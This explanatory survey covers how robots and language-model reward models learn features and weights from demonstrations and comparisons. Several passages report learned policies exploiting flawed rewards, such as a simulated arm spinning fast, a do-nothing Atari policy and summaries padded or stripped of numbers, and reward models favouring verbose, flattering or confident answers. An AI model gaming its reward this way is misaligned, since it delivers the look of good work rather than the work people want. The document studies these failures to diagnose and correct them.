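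Some features are hard to demonstrate even for a person who can name them. Bobu and colleagues cite comfort as an example, since it is unclear where a trace of decreasing comfort should begin. Hard limits are also difficult, because the feature jumps instead of decreasing gradually. It is difficult to give varied examples of slowing down near objects. The researchers suggest that the robot could choose informative starting positions for the person's traces, such as those where several networks trained on the same traces give different outputs.

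The owner also cannot teach a feature by moving the arm if the movement does not change that feature. The owner could teach fullness only by pouring out coffee, and only if the robot had a sensor that registered it. Bobu and colleagues mention a person who wants the robot to carry a favourite mug closer to the table in case it slips. If every mug looks the same in the robot's data, no trace, comparison or similarity judgement can make the network distinguish the favourite. A language model could suggest "whether this is the favourite mug" as a feature, but it could not write code to compute it from those data.

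Features that people don't think of until they matter are even harder to teach. An owner with no laptop in her kitchen, for example, has no reason to teach the machine about closeness to laptops. A similarity question can reveal a feature she would not have thought to name, but only if the paths she is shown differ in that feature. To find a missing feature, ALGAE needs a demonstration that the existing features can't explain.

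A designer could ask a language model in advance what a robot carrying coffee might meet in other rooms. The answer would probably include many irrelevant features, but if the robot could detect laptops, it could then plan cautiously around the first one it met or ask the owner about it. Peng and colleagues did not test this approach; even their simpler methods received a description of the current scene.

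## When features learned from data can replace hand-crafted ones

If a robot computes its features with a network trained on raw data, designers don't have to think of every feature themselves. For example, the positions of a mug and a laptop determine whether one is above the other, so a network that receives both positions could learn to compute this. Researchers have trained such networks in two ways. In one, called joint learning, a single network learns both the features and the reward from a person's demonstrations or comparisons. In the other, they first train an encoder, mostly on data that contain no human judgements, and then fit a linear reward to its outputs.

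### Learning features and reward together

Joint learning can use almost the same rule as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner replace the weighted sum with a neural network r(s) and change its parameters θ in the direction

gradient = Σₛ (observed visits to s − expected visits to s) × ∂r(s)/∂θ

If the mug's owner moves the mug over the laptop less often than the current network predicts, training lowers the network's output for the state above the laptop and adjusts every layer, including the early ones that compute the features. If the reward r is a weighted sum of features φ(s), then ∂r/∂w is φ(s), and the update rule becomes the difference between observed and expected feature totals.

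The network can also learn spatial features. A convolutional layer computes each cell's output from the cells around it, so the network can learn that cells near the laptop are bad from a map that marks only the laptop's own cell. Convolution requires the states to lie on a regular grid. The algorithm also has to solve the whole planning problem after every update, which requires a list of all states and a model of how actions change them.

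Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, avoid both requirements by sampling. The hard part of the maximum-entropy model is Z, the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all paths. They estimate it from M paths that the robot has tried:

Z ≈ (1/M) Σⱼ exp(R(pathⱼ)) / q(pathⱼ)

Here q is the probability that the robot generates a given path. The estimate is most accurate when q is proportional to exp(R), so the robot should mostly try paths that score well under the current reward. It runs its current policy, updates the reward network with the new paths, improves the policy a little, and repeats. Finn and colleagues used this method to teach a real robot two tasks from human demonstrations, without hand-crafted features. One task was to place a dish gently in a plate rack.

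A network that learns from raw states can represent many more rewards that fit the same behaviour than a linear model over a few features can. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes inverse reinforcement learning as ill-posed because infinitely many rewards could explain an expert's behaviour. A short feature list rules out most of them. Finn and colleagues instead use two forms of regularisation to give the reward some of the structure that features would impose. They also suggest keeping the learned policy when there are too few demonstrations to learn a reward that holds everywhere. But a robot that keeps only the policy cannot work out new behaviour when someone moves the dish rack.

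Joint learning also works with comparisons. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a reward network on people's choices between short segments of behaviour. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for such methods, describes these choices with the Bradley-Terry model, where a segment's reward is the sum of the network's outputs over that segment. Training the network on these choices doesn't require solving a planning problem. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 choices take about five hours of human work, which would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage.

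Mehta and Losey turn demonstrations and corrections into comparisons too. Their software makes many slightly distorted copies of the path a person showed, and trains the network to score the original above all of them. This supplies the bad examples that a careful demonstrator never gives. If the owner carries her mug around the laptop, some distorted paths will cross its corner. But the method treats every distortion as worse, so it may also penalise a path that merely removes a wobble. In experiments with real robot arms, the method learned people's tasks more accurately than methods that relied on prior knowledge of the task, particularly when the task was unexpected.

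### A linear reward on a trained encoder

If an encoder already computes useful features, a person's input only has to set their weights. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, applied this idea to Atari games. Their method, Bayesian REX, uses an encoder that turns each game state into 64 numbers. It trains on four tasks whose answers are already in the recorded demonstrations:

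- Identify the action that led from one state to the next.
- Predict the next state from the current one and the action.
- Estimate how much time separates two states.
- Reconstruct the screen from the 64 numbers.

A network could do well on the first task by tracking only the player's movement, while the last task requires some information about everything on the screen. The encoder also learns to predict which of two demonstrations is better. Training on this prediction and the four tasks together worked better than training on either alone.

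Brown and colleagues then freeze the encoder and fit a linear reward to its outputs. Their algorithm repeatedly proposes a change to the weights and decides whether to accept it by comparing how probable the rankings are under the old and new weights. The accepted weights form a sample from the posterior rather than a single best set, so their spread shows how uncertain the reward still is.

Linearity means that each proposal takes very little computation to test, because a demonstration's total reward depends only on its feature totals and the weights. The program runs each demonstration through the encoder once and stores these totals. For the mug, they would be (4, 1) for the direct path and (6, 0) for the detour. Under new weights of (−2, −1), the program could compute the paths' scores, −9 and −12, from these totals alone. With 12 Atari demonstrations and 64 features, a proposal takes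 768 multiplications, however long the demonstrations are. If the deeper layers could change too, the program would have to run every demonstration through the network again for every proposal.

Drawing 100,000 sets of weights took about five minutes on a laptop, while conventional Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would have needed more than ten hours to draw one set. Most of the speedup comes from using rankings, because the conventional method has to learn to play the game again for each candidate reward. Linearity also avoids running the network again for each set of weights. It makes policies easy to evaluate too, because Abbeel and Ng's identity still holds, so the program can measure a policy's feature expectations once and multiply them by every sampled set of weights.

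The demonstrations came from mediocre players, and the learner saw neither the score nor the number of lives. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trained on the average of the sampled rewards. The table compares its game scores with those of T-REX, an earlier method that trains the whole reward network on the same 12 ranked demonstrations, and GAIL, which tries to reproduce the demonstrators' behaviour:

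| Game | Best demonstration | Bayesian REX | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 1,033 | 370 |

Fixing the features did little harm to performance compared with joint learning. Bayesian REX was well ahead in two games, behind in Enduro and about level in the other two. Averaging over the sampled weights mattered in Enduro, where the single most probable set of weights led to a score of only 135. But rankings are not always the best input. On small grids where planning is easy, conventional Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning did significantly better given more than five optimal demonstrations and no rankings.

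### Preferences in the state of a room

A robot can sometimes infer what people want without watching them. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that enters a room where a woman called Alice has been active for some time. An intact vase stands in the middle of the room, and Alice would probably have broken it by now if she did not care about it.

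The robot observes only the current state, so it adds up the probabilities of every past that could have led there:

P(current state | w) = sum of P(past | w) over all pasts that end in the current state

Suppose Alice has crossed the room once, and could have either taken 4 steps and knocked over the vase or taken 6 steps around it. Finding the vase intact multiplies by 7.4 the odds that her weight on a broken vase is −4 rather than 0. The arithmetic is the same as for one observed detour around the laptop.

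Each further crossing would multiply the odds again, so the robot needs to know roughly how long Alice has been active. Overestimating this time weakened the robot's inferences about what to do, but not those about what to avoid. For example, a robot that assumed Alice had taken 100 steps to collect only two apples would infer that she did not want apples very much.

Shah and colleagues tested the method on small grids where the robot's written reward left something out. The robot added the reward it inferred to the written one. They compared this with two general penalties for side effects, one on any change in the features and one on making other states harder to reach:

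| What the robot should do | Penalty on change | Penalty on lost access | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid breaking a vase | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Avoid breaking a moving toy train | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Harvest apples without a written reward | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Put a battery in the train without a written reward for it | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
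| Avoid a vase far from Alice's route | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed |

The robot inferred how bad a broken vase is, but Shah and colleagues had supplied the feature that counts broken vases. The method can infer weights that a designer forgot to specify, but only for features already on the list.

*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the hand-crafted features with features learned by a variational autoencoder, which compresses each state and then tries to reconstruct it. The experiments used simulated bodies with continuous movement, including a pendulum to balance, a one-legged hopper and a running "cheetah". The reward remained linear in the learned features, because one observed state provides too little information to train a reward network. Learning the features and the reward together could produce a reward of 1 for the observed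 state and 0 for everything else.

Replacing the features was not enough, because the program could no longer list every possible past. Lindner and colleagues had a simulator that ran forwards, but they also had to train a policy for the current weights, an inverse policy that guesses the last action, and an inverse model of the environment that guesses the previous state. Each update then has three steps:

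1. Simulate backwards from the observed state to get a possible past.
2. Simulate forwards from the start of that past with the current policy.
3. Raise the weights of features that are more common on the backward path, and lower those of features that are more common on the forward path.

If the current weights reward breaking the vase, the forward path ends with a broken vase. The backward path cannot end that way because it starts from a state in which the vase is intact. The update therefore lowers the weight on broken vases. The inverse models were hard to train, and their errors built up over time, which limited the simulations to about ten steps into the past.

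The table shows average returns after Lindner and colleagues gave the method ten states from an expert policy. Their simpler alternative ignores the past and rewards states whose encodings resemble the observed ones.

| Task | Policy trained on the true reward | Full method | Resemblance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance the pendulum | 1,000 | 335 | 3 |
| Run forwards | 13,236 | 6,917 | 6,245 |
| Run backwards | 13,361 | 7,917 | 12,829 |
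| Hop, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 2,998 | 3,103 |

For running and hopping, most of the success seems to have come from the encoder, since resemblance alone worked about as well or better. The pendulum average comes from three runs with a standard error of 333, which is what one success and two failures would produce. Reasoning about the past helped more with unusual skills. From a single state, the full method learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg, though somewhat erratically, while the simpler alternatives produced nothing similar. Lindner and colleagues judged this from videos because these skills had no true reward to measure.

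### Accurate predictions, bad behaviour

Developers usually test a learned reward on comparisons they kept out of training. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues show that a good result on this test can guarantee little. They simulated robots that reach for a target, feed a person with a spoon and scratch an itch on a person's arm. To get paths of varying quality, they added random actions to an expert policy, and they labelled pairs of paths using the true reward. They trained a network on all 52,326 pairs that 324 paths can form and tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 other paths. They then used reinforcement learning to train one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

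| Task | Test accuracy | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward | Learned reward of the first policy | Learned reward of the second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns show that the problem was the learned reward, not the reinforcement learning algorithm, which found behaviour that scored higher under that reward than good behaviour did. Overfitting does not explain the result, because the network was about as accurate on the test pairs as on the training pairs.

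Even comparing models' accuracy did not reliably show which would lead to a better policy. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the labels, some models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5%. A good path and a bad one usually differ in many ways at once, so a network can order them correctly using the wrong differences. Together with the Atari and simulated-body results, these failures suggest three conditions that learned features must meet.

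### What the encoder has to keep

The encoding must preserve every distinction the person cares about. Self-supervised training does not ensure this, because it favours whatever helps to predict or reconstruct the data. Suppose the coffee in a mug covers 20 of a picture's 10,000 pixels. An autoencoder could discard those pixels with very little reconstruction error, although they show whether the mug holds coffee, which determines whether its owner minds it passing over her laptop.

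Lindner and colleagues met this problem when they returned to the small grids. Two doors mattered there, but only their locations distinguished them from other cells. They did not expect self-supervised training to identify the doors as important, so they kept the hand-crafted features for those tests. The classifier in Lavaland had a similar defect, because none of its labels could represent lava.

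A reward network's inputs may lack the information it needs to learn a feature. In one version of the feeding task, Tien and colleagues removed the food from the reward network's inputs but kept the spoon. A policy trained on the resulting reward succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the inputs included the food. The robot brought the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled the food on the way. The learned reward put too much weight on the spoon's position and some on joint movements irrelevant to the true reward, much as omitted-variable bias would predict. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so information about the food was needed only for learning the reward.

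A network can also fail to learn to use information in its inputs. A successful scratch requires contact with the itch, at a point far enough from the previous contact, without too much force. The network's inputs contained everything needed to work this out, but it did not learn the combination. More data, a larger network and the removal of irrelevant inputs did not solve the problem. Performance improved drastically when Tien and colleagues added a feature marking whether the robot had just scratched successfully. Hand-crafted and learned features can therefore work together, and Mehta and Losey's reward network also accepts any available features alongside the raw state.

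A linear reward on a frozen encoder can only take a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs, so the encoder must also supply any interaction that matters, such as "coffee over the laptop", as a separate output.

Some encoders do keep a distinction that matters. In Beam Rider, Brown and colleagues recorded a person who moved and shot as if playing but tried not to hit any enemies. Bayesian REX gave this recording an average predicted reward of 8.4, compared with 12.4 for a good player, 10.7 for a bad one and 6.6 for someone who deliberately flew into enemy fire. The game scores rank the four recordings in the same order, so the predicted reward depended on more than movement and shooting, although the test had only one recording of each kind.

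### What has to vary in the data

Relevant features must vary separately from irrelevant ones. In the feeding data, almost every path approached the mouth from the front. If a spoon 10 centimetres in front of the mouth is at position +10, one 10 centimetres behind it is at −10. Lower positions were better in nearly all the data, so the network learned to reward them. It then gave a higher reward to a spoon behind the person's head than to one at the mouth. Removing irrelevant inputs could not prevent this mistake, because the spoon's position is relevant.

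Hand-crafted features have the same requirement. In the room with the vase, Alice's most likely routes went over carpets, so Shah and colleagues' robot gave carpets a small positive weight. When the robot did not know where Alice had started, it considered many more routes, including some that avoided the carpets, and the weight fell to about zero. The same uncertainty fixed the failure with the distant vase. From some starting points, Alice's shortest route would have led through the vase, so the intact vase became evidence that she cared about it.

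The requirement is much harder to meet with raw input, which usually contains many irrelevant quantities. In the reaching task, performance fell almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs. Deleting them helped, but deciding which ones to delete takes the same knowledge as writing a feature list. A designer can move a laptop around to separate it from path length, but nobody can do the same for 64 unnamed encoder outputs.

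Varied data is needed even when the reward is correct, because a policy can also learn the wrong feature. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always on the right during training. Agents that received the true reward for reaching the coin could still learn to run right instead.

### States that optimisation reaches

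Learned features must also keep measuring the same thing in the states a machine reaches when it optimises the reward. A formula for the distance between a mug and a laptop works in any room, but a network's output is reliable only near its training data. Optimisation tends to lead away from that data because it favours states where errors raise the reward.

This explains the failure in the reaching task. In the training data, faster movement was weakly correlated with higher reward, and the network learned this. If it adds 0.01 to the reward for each unit of speed, speed contributes at most 0.1 at training speeds of up to 10. At a speed of 1,000, it contributes 10 and can outweigh everything else. The robot folded its arm and spun very fast. The network had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach in the test data, but those data contained no arm spinning that fast.

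Tien and colleagues confirmed the pattern by measuring how far the learned rewards were from the true one. Rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the truth than rewards learned from perfect labels on the training states, but further from it on the states that reinforcement learning reached. The researchers also tried to keep the robot near the training states by penalizing it for leaving them. Performance got even worse, because the network that calculated the penalty gave the algorithm something else to exploit. They still expect that other versions of the penalty could work.

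An encoder needs training data from the states that good behaviour reaches, and collecting that data can require a policy that already behaves well. Lindner and colleagues usually trained their encoders on random movements. A pendulum that moves at random falls over almost immediately, so the inverse model never learned to represent a balanced one. They had to add recordings from an expert policy that could already balance it.

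Uncertainty about the weights can give some warning of this kind of failure. Brown and colleagues noticed that better Beam Rider players also survived longer, so a reward that merely favoured long games might fit the rankings. They tested a policy that does nothing, which keeps the game running until the emulator times out. It scores 0 points, but its average predicted reward was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four partly trained policies. The 5th percentile of its predicted reward was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the best partly trained policy, so a cautious designer who compared 5th percentiles would have rejected it.

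The same check was misleading in Breakout. A policy trained on the learned reward scored 401 points, compared with 32 for the best demonstration, but its 5th percentile was −370. A policy that never released the ball scored 0, and its 5th percentile was +1. The first policy hit layers of bricks that no demonstrator had reached, so the rankings did not show whether hitting them was desirable. A low percentile therefore shows that behaviour is unfamiliar, not necessarily that it is bad.

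Adding one recording of each policy to the rankings, with the good policy above all 12 demonstrations and the useless one below them, resolved the uncertainty. The 5th percentile became +289 for the good policy and −13.5 for the useless one. Christiano and colleagues' method collects such judgements routinely, by asking people for more comparisons while the policy is still training. The new comparisons correct the reward in the states the policy reaches, as long as people can tell whether the new behaviour is good, which is easy in Breakout because anyone can see whether the ball is in play.

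## Reward models built on language models

Most of the reward models that developers use to train language models are still linear, but over thousands of learned features that have no names. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token. To build a reward model, developers remove the final layer, which predicts the next token, and feed in a prompt followed by an answer. The last remaining layer's numbers for the last token serve as features of the whole text. If h is this list of features, a new final layer computes the reward as a weighted sum:

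r(prompt, answer) = w · h(prompt, answer)

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that *reward-lens* (2026) examines, has 4,096 of these features, so the sum has 4,096 weights, in a network of about 8 billion parameters. Developers usually use the Bradley-Terry formula to fit the model to people's comparisons of answers, much as a robot would fit its weights to choices between two paths.

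### Frozen and fine-tuned features

Developers can freeze h and fit only w. The difference h(A) − h(B) is then a fixed list of numbers for each pair of answers, so fitting w is ordinary logistic regression, whose likelihood has no local maxima below the global one. But no choice of w can supply a distinction or an interaction that the frozen h lacks.

The alternative is to fine-tune h together with w, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human feedback. The linear last step then restricts the reward very little. If raters accept a casual tone in a chat but not in a legal letter, an earlier layer can learn to compute "casual legal letter" as a single feature. But the likelihood no longer has a simple shape, and training may weaken features that don't help predict the comparisons.

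Fine-tuning cannot add information that is absent from the prompt and answer, such as who the rater was. It also leaves traces of the original model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on two families of language models, Llama and Gemma, by scoring every token in the vocabulary as a reply to the same prompts. The two families differed systematically in the values their scores favoured, and the original models' probabilities showed similar differences. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and quantity of preference data.

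### What theory guarantees when the features are known

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse the frozen case. They assume that h is known, that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the true reward is exactly w* · h for some weights w*. The estimator ŵ is the set of weights that makes the observed comparisons most probable. With n comparisons and d features, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

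√((ŵ − w*)ᵀ (Σ + λI) (ŵ − w*)) ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²)

Here Σ is the average of (h(A) − h(B))(h(A) − h(B))ᵀ over the compared pairs, B is the largest norm the weights may have, and C is a constant. The small number λ keeps the formula usable when the data don't cover some directions. The factor γ shrinks as the possible rewards grow, because a nearly certain choice reveals little about how much better the winner is.

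Without λ, the left side is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward differences for the pairs that raters compared. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound. But the bound only covers pairs like those in the data, and a language model trained on the reward may produce very different answers.

Zhu and colleagues therefore plan for the worst case, as the cautious robot in Lavaland did. Their algorithm considers all weights within the error bound and measures reward relative to a reference vector v, for which they suggest the most common feature vector in the data. The policy's loss compared with the best possible policy is at most

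(error bound) × ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) × (average h of the best answers − v)‖

The second factor measures coverage. Suppose h has two features, accuracy and humour. Every compared pair differs by 1 in accuracy, but only one pair in 100 also differs by 1 in humour, in a random direction. If the best answers differ from v by 1 in accuracy, the coverage factor is about 1. If they differ by 1 in humour instead, it is about 10, so the same guarantee requires about 100 times as many comparisons. If no pair differs in humour, the factor is 1/√λ and the bound stays at or above C × B however many comparisons raters make.

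Even a correct list of features may not be enough without caution. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible answers in which a policy that simply trusts ŵ loses at least 0.1 on average for any number of comparisons n above one. The cautious policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Trusting ŵ can fail because an answer that raters compared only once, and happened to prefer, can get an extremely high score. The cautious algorithm is hard to apply directly to a neural network, but they argue that their result justifies the common practice of penalising a language model for moving far from its starting behaviour.

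The guarantee assumes that the true reward is linear in h. If the reward is instead w* · h + m, where no weights on h can express m, the estimator assigns some of m to the features that correlate with it, which is omitted-variable bias again. As n grows, the set of plausible weights shrinks around the biased values, so the algorithm becomes less cautious without becoming more accurate. A bound for this case would need an extra term for m that more comparisons could not reduce. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar criticism, that worst-case planning of this kind accounts for the limited number of comparisons but not for uncertainty about the features that pretraining provides.

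### Length and style

Suppose raters care only about whether an answer is correct, with a weight of 2, but h does not represent correctness. If the chance of being correct rises by 0.25 with each extra 100 words, the learned reward will rise by about 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 per 100 words. This helps predict the raters' choices on ordinary answers, but a wrong answer with 1,000 words of padding gains 5, more than the 2 that raters assign to correctness.

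Preference data do contain such correlations. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), raters tend to prefer longer answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolates individual features of style and compares models' preferences with people's. The models preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the more verbose one 60.1% of the time. On average, the features studied had a correlation of +0.36 with the trained models' preferences but −0.12 with human preferences, so the models were not just reproducing people's tastes.

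Newer reward models can wrongly penalise length instead of favouring it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses mathematics questions, because a correct answer can be short or long. A language model expanded correct answers to an average of 477 words. An older reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, favoured verbosity, while some state-of-the-art models penalised it. A reward model can therefore give length too much positive or negative weight, and correcting one error may introduce the other.

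Some benchmarks now test whether reward models favor style over quality. In the hard setting of RM-Bench, the better answer has a plainer style than the worse one, and *SteerRM* (2026) notes that many reward models do little better than chance there. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests for seven kinds of superficial preference, such as a preference for assertive, flattering or authoritative-sounding answers.

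Other benchmarks contain the same shortcuts as the training data. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for surface features that distinguish preferred from rejected answers in RewardBench 2, a widely used test of reward models. In the safety questions, an apologetic refusal identified the label with perfect precision. In another category, nine of the ten strongest features were structural, such as length and formatting. In the questions about following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features was significant. A reward model could therefore get part of the test right without judging content, although *UNMASK* did not check whether any model does so.

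### Ensembles that share their errors

A developer who does not know which features are misleading could train several reward models and distrust answers on which the models disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues tested how well this works. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times per task. This gave 25 reward models for each task and size, all with similar accuracy on held-out comparisons.

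The models agreed less when the researchers used them to select answers. Given 16 candidates, two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different answers more than half the time on two of the tasks. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more, so they were also more likely to overrate the same answers.

The researchers then averaged the scores of five models at a time and used the average to select summaries. The table shows how often these summaries beat those of the starting model, according to a larger reward model:

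| What selected the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same pretraining and different fine-tuning | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining | 90% |

Even the most diverse ensembles failed when all their members made the same mistake. In one task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the training data were lists. After reinforcement learning on an ensemble's reward, about 50% of the assistant's answers were lists. In another task, summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. In a third, which rewarded only factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid errors. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so disagreement among members didn't reveal the problem.

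One possible reason for these limits is that linear heads on the same h all miss any feature h leaves out, even if they disagree about how much the other features count. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes earlier work that compared ensembles of linear heads with ensembles whose members also adapted the layers below. The adapted ensembles were more effective against reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the learned reward. But Eisenstein and colleagues found that even models pretrained separately share errors, possibly because they learned from similar text and the same comparisons.

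### Named attributes

Another approach is to name the learned features, so that people can inspect how much each one contributes. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a model with 19 named objectives, including helpfulness, truthfulness, verbosity, safety and code readability. The ratings for these objectives come from eight datasets, some rated by humans and some by GPT-4.

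Wang and colleagues started from an existing Bradley-Terry reward model based on Llama-3 8B and froze its h. They fitted one linear function of h to the ratings for each objective. A second, smaller network, called the gate, computes a weight for each objective from the prompt, so safety can count heavily for a dangerous request and very little for a mathematics problem. These weights are never negative and always add up to 1.

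Most of the 19 scores turned out to correlate strongly with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues corrected each one:

corrected score = score − λᵢ × verbosity score

Each λᵢ was chosen so that the corrected score had no rank correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. The correction also removes credit for length when a longer answer is more complete, and the correlation may not be zero on other kinds of prompts.

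For any one prompt, the final reward is still a linear function of h, because the gate only mixes linear scores. The weights can now change from prompt to prompt, which allows interactions between the prompt and the objectives. The table compares ArmoRM with the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its features, on the first version of RewardBench:

| Category | Bradley-Terry model | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
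| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Hard chat | 65.1 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 |
| Earlier test sets | 74.9 | 74.3 |
| Overall | 83.6 | 89.0 |

Since h was frozen, ArmoRM had only the information about an answer that was already in the original model's last layer. The improvement must come from using the same features differently, so the original model's weights were part of its problem. Comparing the two models does not show how much of the gain came from the gate and how much from the additional ratings and comparisons. A score also may not measure the quality it is named after, as the correlations with verbosity show.

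### Personal weights over shared features

ArmoRM's weights depend on the prompt but not on the person. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give each person h their own weights over shared features:

rₕ(prompt, answer) = φ(prompt, answer) · wₕ

Training requires an anonymous label that shows which comparisons came from the same rater. The network learns φ and every rater's weights together. For a new user, the developer freezes φ and fits only the new weights. Barreto and colleagues also prove a bound on the prediction error. For a fixed number of raters, this bound never reaches zero, however many comparisons each rater makes. For a fixed total number of comparisons, it is lowest when every comparison comes from a newly sampled rater.

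One test of the method used simulated raters. Each rater liked or disliked each of 13 measurable features, such as an answer's length or its number of adverbs, so there were 8,192 possible raters. The model was not given these features and had to learn its own from comparisons. With 32 learned features and 10 comparisons from each of 500 new raters, it predicted their other choices correctly about 70% of the time.

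Barreto and colleagues refitted the last layer of an ordinary reward model, trained without rater labels, to each user and found no improvement. They conclude that the model's features did not capture how users differ. This makes sense. If half of the raters like long answers and half dislike them, length does not help predict the pooled choices, so training does little to preserve it. A pretrained model may therefore contain a feature that training on pooled preferences removes. But the last layer of a language model has far more than 32 weights, so 10 comparisons may have been too few to refit it.

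The simulated raters also suited the method, because their preferences were weighted sums of shared features. A more realistic test used existing reward models to simulate the users, and the method matched or outperformed the alternatives in most cases. These models represent averages over many people, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work for real individuals.

### Readable features in preference data

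A sparse autoencoder finds readable features without a list of names. It rewrites a vector x as a sum of a few directions from a larger learned set:

x ≈ z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₘvₘ

Most of the numbers zⱼ are 0 for any given text, which makes it easier to see what the texts that activate a feature have in common. For a reward model's h, w · h is then approximately the sum of zⱼ × (w · vⱼ), so each readable feature gets a weight of w · vⱼ. The forum post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* uses sparse autoencoders to find the features that most affect the score of a 7-billion-parameter reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds one into the reward model and reports features for ethical considerations and for structured, analytical content. *SparseRM* (2025) uses one to find directions relevant to preferences, then trains a small reward head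 on them.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, apply the technique to the comparisons themselves. They convert both answers in each pair into vectors with a general-purpose text encoder, subtract one vector from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder has 32 features, and an average of four are active for each pair. A language model describes each feature in words, and the researchers keep only descriptions that correctly predict when the feature is active. They measure how each feature affects an answer's chance of winning when length is held constant.

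| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots | Headings, lists and bold text | +19% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31% |
| HH-RLHF, Anthropic's comparisons | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7% |

Across seven datasets, these features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A fine-tuned reward model reached 0.766. A few dozen readable features can therefore provide about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance. The features also matched 60.4% of the reasons annotators wrote for their choices, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. The effects in the table are correlations, so they do not prove that headings caused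 anyone to prefer an answer.

Movva and colleagues also distinguish the preferences that a dataset can measure from those its raters express. The answers in PRISM, another dataset, came from 21 different language models and varied mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. The answers in Community Alignment came from one model instructed to reflect diverse values, and varied more in topic. Developers can check how the answers vary before paying anyone to compare them, and so find out which directions Σ, in Zhu and colleagues' terms, will cover.

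### Missing features and wrong weights

In the best-documented failures, reward models can detect a feature, such as length or formatting, but give it too much weight, whether positive or negative. Sometimes the weight is correct for predicting approval, and the mistake is to treat approval as a measure of quality. LMArena's users, for example, favoured formatted answers, so a reward model that learns this predicts their choices better. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that the models it tested also mispredicted people's preferences.

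Better labels can correct such weights without new features. Movva and colleagues used the refusal feature to find and relabel harmful examples in the LMArena data, which improved safety on RewardBench 2 by 37% without reducing overall performance. On Community Alignment, they fitted personal weights for selected features only, so a developer could adapt a chatbot to a user's taste in formatting but not to their politics.

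Correcting one feature at a time is less reliable. ODIN, a method discussed in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), splits the reward into a quality part and a length part, then discards the length part. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that such fixes redirect optimisation towards other misleading features. A policy that can no longer gain reward from length might sound more confident or agree with the user instead. This happens only if the reward model relies on several correlated features, but the paper lists many that current models respond to, including redundant whitespace and invented supporting details.

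Researchers also have to know which features to correct. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses formulas to measure five: the number of characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers, and the overlap in wording. These are also hand-crafted features, but here the designer lists what should not count toward the reward, and any misleading feature left off the list keeps its weight.

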